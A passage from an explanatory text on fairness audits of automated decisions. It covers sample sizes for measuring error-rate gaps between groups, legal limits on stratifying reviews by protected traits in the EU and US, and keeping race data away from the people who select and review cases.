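The power allocation reduces the ratio between review rates from 27 to about four. The burden is smaller still if reviewers can work from existing files without contacting anyone. Waiting a year for results can remove the need for oversampling. A uniform sample of 2,000 a month includes about 1,200 group members over a year, and the interval for the year's average difference in error rates is ±0.8 points.

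The law may also limit the use of protected traits to decide whom to review. European data protection law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity or health only on certain grounds. The EU's AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias, with safeguards. In the United States, courts apply their strictest test when a public body treats people differently because of race. An auditor should therefore take legal advice before stratifying by race. Choosing neighbourhoods for their racial make-up could raise the same objection.

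It is usually safer to select cases by claim type or risk score and use group membership only in the analysis. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a separate, restricted environment and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. An audit team could similarly keep data on race away from the people who select and review cases.
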